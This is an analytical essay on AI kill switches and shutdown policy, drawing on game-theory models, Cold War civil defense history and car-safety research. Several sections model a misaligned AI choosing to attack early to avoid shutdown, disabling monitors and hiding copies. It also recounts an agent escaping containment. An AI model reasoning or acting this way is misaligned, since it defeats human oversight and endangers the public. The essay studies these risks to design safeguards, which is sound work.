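A misaligned AI that learns of plans to shut it down might act before it is ready. Imagine that such an AI has a 20 percent chance of taking control if it acts now, and would have a 50 percent chance if it could wait until next year. It cares only about succeeding, and a failed attempt would be its last. If *q* is the chance that people shut it down before next year, it does better by acting now when:

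0.20 > (1 − *q*) × 0.50

This is true when *q* is more than 60 percent. A moderate risk of shutdown would not make the AI act early, but a high one would.

Early action cancels only part of the benefit of a shutdown system. With no risk of shutdown, this AI would wait and have a 50 percent chance of success. With an 80 percent risk, waiting would give it only a 10 percent chance, so it would act now and have a 20 percent chance. People are still much safer than they would be without the system.

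The timing of defenses also matters. If everyone knows that a new safeguard will cut the AI's chance of success next year from 50 to 25 percent, the AI should act now if its risk of shutdown exceeds 20 percent, instead of 60 percent without the safeguard. A safeguard that immediately halves its chances of success both now and next year leaves the threshold at 60 percent. It is therefore better to install safeguards before an AI is capable enough to exploit the delay, and unwise to tell a suspect model when the next safeguard will arrive.

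#### If cooperation also pays

Now suppose the AI also values cooperation. It values taking control at 100 points, cooperating for another year or more at 60 in total, and failure or shutdown at zero. The 50 percent chance of taking control next year is worth 50 points, so the AI would rather cooperate than wait to attack. Attacking now is still worth 20 points.

| Chance of shutdown before next year | AI that values only success | AI that also values cooperation |
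|---|---|---|
| 10% | Waits to attack | Cooperates |
| 50% | Waits to attack | Cooperates |
| 80% | Attacks now | Attacks now |

The threshold for attacking now rises only slightly, from 60 to about 67 percent. More importantly, the second AI no longer plans to attack at all below this threshold. If cooperation were worth only 30 points, nothing would change, because waiting to attack would still be worth more.

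Threatening an AI with shutdown is therefore most counterproductive when the AI would otherwise have cooperated. An 80 percent risk of shutdown would turn such an AI into an attacker. To avoid this, people would have to make shutdown depend on what the AI does, so that a system that behaved well would have good reason to expect to keep running.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models the choice over a longer period. The AI in the model earns one unit of reward for each step it keeps running, and values each step's reward at 99 percent of the previous one. If people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down at every step, cooperation is worth about 50 units. Taking control removes that risk and is worth 99 units, so the AI would give up almost 49 units of reward to do it.

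Saklakov assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds, which makes confrontation look far more attractive than it might be. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the AI would need about a 51 percent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside. Reducing a cooperative AI's risk of shutdown from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step would raise the required chance to about 92 percent. This supports the case for conditional shutdown, as long as people can tell a cooperative AI from one that is pretending to cooperate.

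### Giving an AI something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law gives a misaligned AI little reason to cooperate. The developer owns the AI and can delete or retrain it at will. The developer also has a commercial reason to do so, because a better-aligned replacement would be more valuable. The AI can therefore expect to be replaced even if it never harms anyone.

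They model this as a game in which people and the AI each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

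The AI and people each get more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to treat it as badly as they can.

Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be deleted would be a fragile remedy. In their model, such a right makes obedience worth 1,500 to the AI and leaves people with 3,500. Both do better than in a fight, and people do better than if they left the AI alone. But if the prize for a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would want to keep more than 3,000, which together exceed what there is to share. The AI might also doubt that people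 would honor a right that cost them money.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. An AI might provide a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Both sides would gain from each trade, and the prospect of many more trades would make peace worth more to them than winning a conflict. Courts could then fine an AI that broke the law, because it would have property to lose.

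The proposal applies to AIs in a wide range around human ability. People can control weaker AIs without it, and an AI that could easily overpower humanity might have no reason to trade. The model also treats all people as one player and all AIs as another, but one company could keep its promises while another broke them, and an AI might trust neither.

The greatest drawback for recovery is that an AI with its own money and servers would be much harder to stop. In the earlier example of an agent on leased hardware, investigators could treat its secret accounts as evidence of wrongdoing. If AIs could legally rent servers, a dangerous agent's preparations might look like ordinary business. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs might use their rights to gain power, but expect the incentive to keep trading to outweigh this. That is a lot to rely on before anyone has tested it. A smaller step,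 such as a credible promise to preserve a retired model's weights, would reduce what the AI loses by cooperating and would not give it property.

#### Gruetzemacher's case that resilience deters

Gruetzemacher expects preparation to make an adversarial AI less likely to attack. If society can survive without its networks for a while, officials can credibly threaten to cut them off, and the AI has to plan for more ways to fail. He limits this claim to adversarial systems, because deterrence can't prevent an accident.

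This seems to contradict Salib and Goldstein, who say that threats can't deter an AI with nothing to lose. Both claims can be right about different AIs. If an AI is certain that people will delete it tomorrow, even a 1 percent chance of escape is better than none. Resilience won't deter that AI, but it will make an escape attempt less likely to succeed. An AI that expects to keep running has more to lose, so resilience may deter it.

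Mueller makes a similar point about states in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Defenses that are likely to defeat an attack may still not deter it if the attacker has little to lose by trying. An AI has the least to lose when it expects to be shut down whether or not it attacks. Resilience and a reason to cooperate therefore work better together than either does alone.

None of this makes a strong case against building shutdown systems. Developers already replace their models regularly, so an AI that objects to replacement has a reason to act early whether or not the government has a kill switch. Giving up the switch would leave most of that motive in place and remove the means of stopping the AI if it acted.

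### Who else might use the switch

A kill switch could also be destabilizing if the wrong people gained control of it. Suppose two rival countries both rely on AI to run their factories and armed forces, and each has a central kill switch that the other might be able to hack. Whoever struck first could disable the other's AI systems within minutes, so in a crisis each country would have a reason to strike first.

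The risk depends on how much a single switch can turn off. A central authority that licensed every AI chip would be an attractive target, because a thief with its keys might block license renewals everywhere. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, the government would instead send orders to individual companies, whose staff could question a suspicious order. This is slower, but an attacker would have to fool several companies to do the same damage.

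A rogue AI could also use the shutdown switch. It might turn off the models that monitor it or the AI tools that responders use to find its copies. Responders should therefore be able to keep a few defensive systems running during a general shutdown, on separate machines that the main switch can't reach.

Governments might also use a lawful off switch for AI for political ends. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government cut off almost all internet access in the country for about five days. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests or conflicts. A government that cuts off the internet to silence its opponents would probably be willing to cut off an AI service that helped them organize.

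Requiring several people to authorize a shutdown makes it harder to misuse but could also delay the response to a real emergency. In a hypothetical example, five officials each hold a key. Each key has a 2 percent chance of being stolen or misused in a given year, and each official has a 90 percent chance of being reachable in an emergency.

| Keys needed | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance of reaching enough officials |
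|---|---|---|
| Any one | 9.6% | More than 99.9% |
| Any two | 0.4% | More than 99.9% |
| All five | Almost zero | 59% |

Requiring two keys removes most of the risk of misuse with almost no loss of speed, whereas requiring all five would often make the switch useless. These figures depend on the keys being independent. A flaw in the software that checks the keys could defeat all five at once, a danger a country could reduce by requiring someone at each data center to confirm the order in person. A president who could dismiss the officials holding the keys might also control every key. Giving at least one key to a judge or another official the president can't remove could make that less likely.

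## The argument that defenses encourage risk-taking

A shelter program could make war more likely even if no rival noticed it. If a government believed that most of its citizens would survive a nuclear war, it might bargain less patiently and accept more dangerous confrontations. Similarly, a company that trusts its kill switch might release an AI model it would otherwise have tested for another six months.

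### Moral hazard, risk compensation and false assurance

Moral hazard means taking more risk because one is protected from the loss or because others will bear it. A cyclist with theft insurance may stop locking the bicycle because the insurer will pay for a new one. Risk compensation means being less careful because the danger itself has shrunk. A driver with better brakes may go faster in the rain and still be safer than before. False assurance means trusting protection that doesn't work, as when a driver speeds up because a mechanic falsely claims to have fixed the brakes.

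Making the decision-maker pay for the damage reduces moral hazard. It won't help a driver who sincerely believes that their broken brakes work. That driver needs an inspection instead. Risk compensation may need no remedy if everyone ends up safer, but pedestrians could reasonably object if only the driver is safer.

A rollback plan could lead a developer to take more risk, whether or not that risk is justified. If the plan cuts the time needed to withdraw a bad model from a week to an hour, the developer can sensibly test a little less. If hospitals would bear most of the harm from a failed rollback, the developer may test less than it should. And if the plan covers only the developer's own servers while copies are running elsewhere, the developer's confidence in it is misplaced.

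### The charge against shelters

Critics of civil defense thought shelters would make nuclear war seem survivable, so the public would tolerate a riskier foreign policy. They thought leaders with their own bunkers would then risk the lives of people who had none.

Social scientists took up the issue in the months after President Kennedy's shelter speech of July 1961. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm and his colleague Michael Maccoby argued against shelters in the magazine *Commentary* (Fromm and Maccoby, 1962). In February 1962, eight academics issued a pamphlet that called survival nearly impossible. One of them, Otto Klineberg, argued that shelters were dangerous because they "reduce our will to find a peaceful solution", according to Real Time 1960s' *Specialists Cast Doubt on National Shelter Program*. A Harvard Crimson article, *Conference Calls Shelter Program Possible Peril*, lists related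 worries that shelters might draw money and attention away from economic aid and from efforts to control international tensions, leaving leaders fewer peaceful options in a crisis.

The claim that shelters encourage risk-taking fits easily with the claim that they are useless, unlike the claim that they provoke rivals. People only have to believe in a shelter for it to change their behavior, and the harm is greatest if they are wrong. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, called civil defense an illusion because no program could protect equally well against every kind of attack an enemy might choose. Schwartz (1961) reviewed Piel's article in *The Illusion of Civil Defence* and found it an excellent summary of the problems but not a convincing proof that civil defense was an illusion.

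False assurances about fallout shelters were common in 1961. *Life* magazine told readers that they could be among the 97 percent who survived if they followed its advice. Within four months, according to Susquehanna University's *Fallout Shelters*, the magazine had dropped that figure and claimed only that shelters would "somewhat increase the chances of survival".

#### Jones and the shovels

The most famous example came twenty years later, when the journalist Robert Scheer interviewed T. K. Jones, a deputy under secretary of defense in the Reagan administration. Jones advised people to dig a hole, cover it with a couple of doors and pile three feet of earth on top. According to Time, he said, "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it." Scheer took the title of his 1982 book, *With Enough Shovels*, from the remark. In it, he argued that people who thought a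 nuclear war could be fought and won had taken over American policy.

Kelly reports in *Thomas K. Jones, Arms Negotiator Who Made the Derided ‘Enough Shovels’ Remark* that Jones told senators the press had misinterpreted him, but that Scheer had taped the interview. Kirkus Reviews (1982) explains that Jones meant anyone with a shovel could dig a fallout shelter. That is sound advice for a family downwind of an attack, but it is absurd to predict that the whole country could survive that way.

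The remark is good evidence that a senior official overestimated simple shelters, but weak evidence that this belief made American policy more reckless. Jones did not run foreign policy, and Congress refused much of the civil defense money the administration wanted.

In another of Scheer's interviews, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said he worried less about an actual nuclear war than about how the nuclear balance affected "our willingness to take risks in local situations", according to the Peace Calendar. Perle was talking about weapons, but shelters could have the same effect if leaders take more risks when they expect to come out of a war better than their opponent.

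### Kahn and Wigner reply

Herman Kahn largely accepted that protection would make a country more willing to take risks, but he thought this was sometimes good. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, and Kahn doubted that the Soviet Union would believe the promise if keeping it meant the death of most Americans. Civil defense would make the promise more credible, so the Soviet Union would be less likely to test it. In Time's *Civil Defense Coffins or Shields*, he claimed that civil defense could save millions of lives and might be crucial to the survival of Western ideals.

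In *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn described asking Americans how many deaths the country should accept to honor that promise. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, most settled on a figure between 10 million and 60 million. These conversations weren't a formal survey, but they show how defenses might encourage risk-taking in the way critics described. The civil defense agency estimated that a war would kill 122 million Americans without protection and 20 million after an evacuation. Anyone who told Kahn 60 million should have rejected war in the first case but accepted it in the second.

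Eugene Wigner, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who led civil defense research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, worried about the risks of having no protection. He argued that if only the Soviet Union could protect its people, it could evacuate its cities and then make demands that the United States would find very hard to refuse.

Wigner's reply works best if the other side already has effective defenses, and the CIA doubted that the Soviet Union did. Kahn's reply depends on the opponent backing down. If both countries build shelters and take a firmer stance, each may expect the other to yield, and a dispute that neither would otherwise have fought over could end in war. So Kahn and the critics disagreed less about how protection would affect leaders than about how the confrontation would end.

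### Kennedy's questions in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis offers a rare record of a president discussing civil defense while deciding how much risk to take. On October 23, 1962, the day after announcing a naval blockade of Cuba, Kennedy asked his civil defense chief, Steuart Pittman, what could be done for Americans within range of the Soviet missiles there.

About 92 million people lived in that area. Pittman reported shelter space for 40 million of them, although much of it did not yet have supplies. Kennedy said the most likely problem in the next ten days was a decision to invade Cuba, after which the Soviets might fire some of the missiles. According to *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, he asked about an evacuation, which Pittman discouraged, and about what the government could do with five to seven days' notice if 10 or 15 of the missiles hit the United States.

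Officials suggested smaller steps, such as moving food and putting up shelter signs. John McCone, the director of central intelligence, concluded that "not very much could or would be done" and that anything they did would alarm the public (CIA's *Executive Committee Meeting on 23 Oct. 1962*, 1962). Kennedy still asked Pittman for a special plan for the southeastern states during a possible invasion (JFK Library's *Record of Action of the Second Meeting of the Executive Committee*, 1962).

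Kennedy's questions are roughly what the critics would have predicted. He was considering a dangerous invasion and wanted to know whether he could reduce the harm it might cause. But any president who cared about the public would have asked the same questions, and the record doesn't show that Pittman's answer changed Kennedy's mind about invading. Kennedy had other strong reasons for caution, and the crisis ended when Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

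Poor protection also didn't stop either leader from taking great risks. Kennedy kept preparing an invasion force after hearing how few shelters were ready. Khrushchev sent the missiles to Cuba when the Soviet civil defense program had only just restarted. The program grew fastest later, while relations with the United States were generally improving. This timing doesn't suggest that shelters made Soviet leaders reckless, though too much else changed over those years to conclude that shelters made them careful.

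#### Leaders with bunkers

Officials were better protected than the public. The president could go to a bunker at the White House and then to Mount Weather, a large underground complex in Virginia. On October 26 the Office of Emergency Planning's *Emergency Evacuation Plan for the Justices of the Supreme Court* (1962) arranged for a helicopter to collect the justices and congressional leaders after a public warning. According to the historian Alice George in the JFK Library's *Duck and Cover* (2022), fewer than a third of Americans had a place in a shelter, and most shelters had no signs or supplies.

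A bunker protects a leader's life much better than it protects his family, his country or his place in history. The White House had a separate plan to drive staff members' families out of the capital, but the press secretary, Pierre Salinger, later wrote that officials would have had to tell their families they were on their own. Jacqueline Kennedy asked her husband not to send her and the children away, even if there was no room for them in the shelter. The bunker therefore created some moral hazard, but it would have created more for leaders who cared only about their own survival.

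#### What the public made of civil defense

Civil defense might also have made people more afraid of war by forcing them to think about it. In a secret report to President Eisenhower, the Panel on the Human Effects of Nuclear Weapons Development (1956) judged that greater awareness of nuclear weapons' effects would tend to restrain leaders from starting a general war. The panel wanted to involve the public heavily in civil defense and expected this to increase support for efforts to prevent war. It had no measurements to prove this, and its members felt less qualified to judge this than the other questions they considered.

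Surveys of shelter owners also can't easily show whether having a shelter makes people more willing to risk war. In April 1963 a Science News headline read *Shelter Owners Pro-War*. Even if shelter owners were more willing to fight than their neighbors, the shelters may not have been the cause, because people who already expected a war had more reason to build one. A better test would compare the same people's views before and after they got a shelter.

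### Car safety rules as a test

Researchers have much better data on how drivers respond to protection. In the late 1960s the US government began requiring seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety equipment in new cars. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman found evidence that drivers had taken more risks since the rules began, and concluded that more deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car had offset the lives saved inside it.

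Other researchers soon disputed this. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to studies in which seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, examined changes over time and found some extra risk-taking, but the direct benefits of the equipment appeared to far outweigh it. In a 2003 study of seat belt laws, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers who wore them became more dangerous to others.

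Some protections do seem to change behavior. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely. It also describes a 2010 study of NASCAR, the American stock car racing series. After NASCAR required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint, serious driver injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race rose.

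The car studies suggest that people don't generally take enough extra risk to cancel the whole benefit of protection. But AI companies are more likely to do so than ordinary motorists. Like racing drivers, they compete, so a company that doesn't use the extra margin of safety to go faster may lose to one that does. Motorists also learn from near misses every week, whereas an AI developer might never find out how well its shutdown plan works against a model that resists.

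### Whether recovery plans make release easier to justify

Defenses already encourage risk-taking to some extent. OpenAI defends what it calls iterative deployment, releasing systems in stages and learning from how people use them. This makes sense only if the company can correct its mistakes, so the ability to withdraw a model is part of the case for releasing it.

It can be reasonable to take more risk when a release can be undone quickly. If OpenAI had expected rolling back the flattering version of GPT-4o to take six months instead of about a day, it might have given more weight to its expert testers' unease. But the company attributes the release to good test results, so this is a guess.

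The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, even though it could presumably have released the model and rolled it back later. But in the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, the company ran a highly capable model without many of its usual safeguards. That would have been sensible only if the test environment could contain the model, which it couldn't. This was probably a case of false assurance, though in a test rather than a release.

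None of these cases shows what the developer would have done without a way to recover, so the size of the effect is unknown. To measure it, outsiders would need records of release meetings, including which models a company held back and the reasons it gave. They could then check whether companies shortened their safety tests after improving their shutdown systems.

Public support for pausing AI development might also fall if voters heard that every large model had a working off switch, whether or not the switch would stop the most dangerous systems. Frazier and Klaassen cite a September 2026 poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that goes further than a kill switch: it would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced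 AI development. A pollster could test the effect of reassurance by describing a kill switch to half the respondents before asking about a pause.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar concern when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have barred developers from training a large model until they had a way to fully shut it down. Newsom objected that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. His objection supports wider coverage more than it supports having no shutdown requirement.

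### How much extra risk would cancel the benefit

In the earlier invented example, better preparation cut unrecovered failures from 28 to 19 out of every 100. But if developers became so confident that there were 147 failures instead of 100, about 28 would again be unrecovered. The gain disappears if confidence makes failures more than about 47 percent more frequent:

28 ÷ 19 ≈ 1.47

This counts every unrecovered failure equally. The margin is much smaller if an extreme failure does 100 times as much harm as an intermediate one.

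| How harm works | Increase in all failures that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| Every unrecovered failure counts the same | About 47% |
| Extreme failures do 100 times the harm, and one in ten unrecovered intermediate failures becomes extreme | About 9% |
| Extreme failures do 100 times the harm, and intermediate failures never become extreme | Less than 1% |

The last row is alarming only if overconfidence increases every kind of failure equally. Developers might instead take extra risks only with systems they could probably stop. If only the intermediate failures became more common, their number could double, from 30 to 60, before the benefit disappeared, however much worse the extreme failures are. So it matters a great deal whether developers can tell which systems their plans would work on. The most harmful mistake would be to relax testing for a potential superintelligence because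 the company had a good plan for ordinary agents.

The outcome is worse still if the preparation doesn't work at all but developers believe in it and allow 47 percent more failures. People would then fail to recover from about 41 failures, compared with 28 if nobody had prepared.

### Making the developer bear the cost

When recovery fails, much of the burden falls on people who had no part in the decision to take the risk. Hugging Face had to contain an attack by another company's agents, and Australian officials had to investigate a breach that an OpenAI test had caused. OpenAI bore some of the burden too, since it paused some of its training, but it would have received most of the profit if the research had gone well.

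Liability could correct some of this by making developers pay for the damage they cause, which would also give them a reason to find out whether their shutdown systems work. The European Union's revised product liability directive, due to apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so people harmed by defective software will be able to claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

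Liability is weak against the largest disasters because no company could pay for them. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, which is an expected cost to society of $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected cost is at most $1 billion. It will therefore take too little care, even if the courts work perfectly.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution in which courts impose extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. A developer whose agent escaped for a day and did $1 million of damage might have to pay far more than that, to reflect what could have happened. Courts would find the risk of catastrophe very hard to estimate, and developers would have another reason to hide near misses. But the developer would pay before a catastrophe happened, while it could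 still afford to.

Legislators could also make moral hazard worse by accident. If a law protected developers from lawsuits whenever they had an approved kill switch, they would have little incentive to keep improving the switch once it was approved.

### Drills and proof before release

A written recovery plan can help a company get permission for something dangerous long before the plan is needed. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans that reassure people without being likely to work "fantasy documents". One of his examples is the plan for cleaning up oil spills in Alaska's Prince William Sound, under which equipment was supposed to reach a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, the response barge was out of service and took about 14 hours to arrive.

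An unannounced drill might have exposed that problem, and drills could do the same for AI. An outside evaluator could choose a model, ask the developer to stop every running copy, and time how long that takes. Such a drill before the Hugging Face breach might have revealed the version of the model that OpenAI at first overlooked.

An easy drill could add to the false assurance. Shutting down a cooperative model under calm conditions is very little evidence that the developer could shut down one that has stolen credentials and tampered with the logs. In some drills, a team should therefore play the AI, with whatever access the AI might plausibly have obtained, and the developer should not know in advance which copies the team has hidden.

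Regulators could also require proof of a working shutdown before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would oblige large developers to keep the ability to stop their models, but a test before launch would come when refusing permission would still cause relatively little disruption. The US nuclear industry shows that such a requirement can restrain a company. After the Three Mile Island accident, regulators made emergency planning a condition for licensing plants. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but the county government decided that people could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in the planning. The plant closed without operating commercially.

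Shoreham also shows how blunt this tool can be, since opponents of nuclear power could use the evacuation plan to stop a plant they disliked for other reasons. Banking has a milder version, in which the largest US banks must submit plans for how they could fail without a government rescue. In 2016 regulators rejected five of these banks' plans. The banks kept operating while they fixed the problems, but faced tighter restrictions if they didn't. An AI regulator could similarly limit a model to fewer customers, or keep it out of hospitals, until the developer passes a realistic drill.

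Passing the shutdown drill should not exempt the developer from other safety tests. A regulator could first decide whether the model was safe enough to release assuming shutdown would fail, and only then ask for proof that shutdown would work. This would be too strict for a chatbot whose worst likely fault is flattery, because a rollback can correct most of the harm. But the developer of a model that might copy itself to other people's machines should have to pass both tests, since the model could be out of reach before anyone shut it down.
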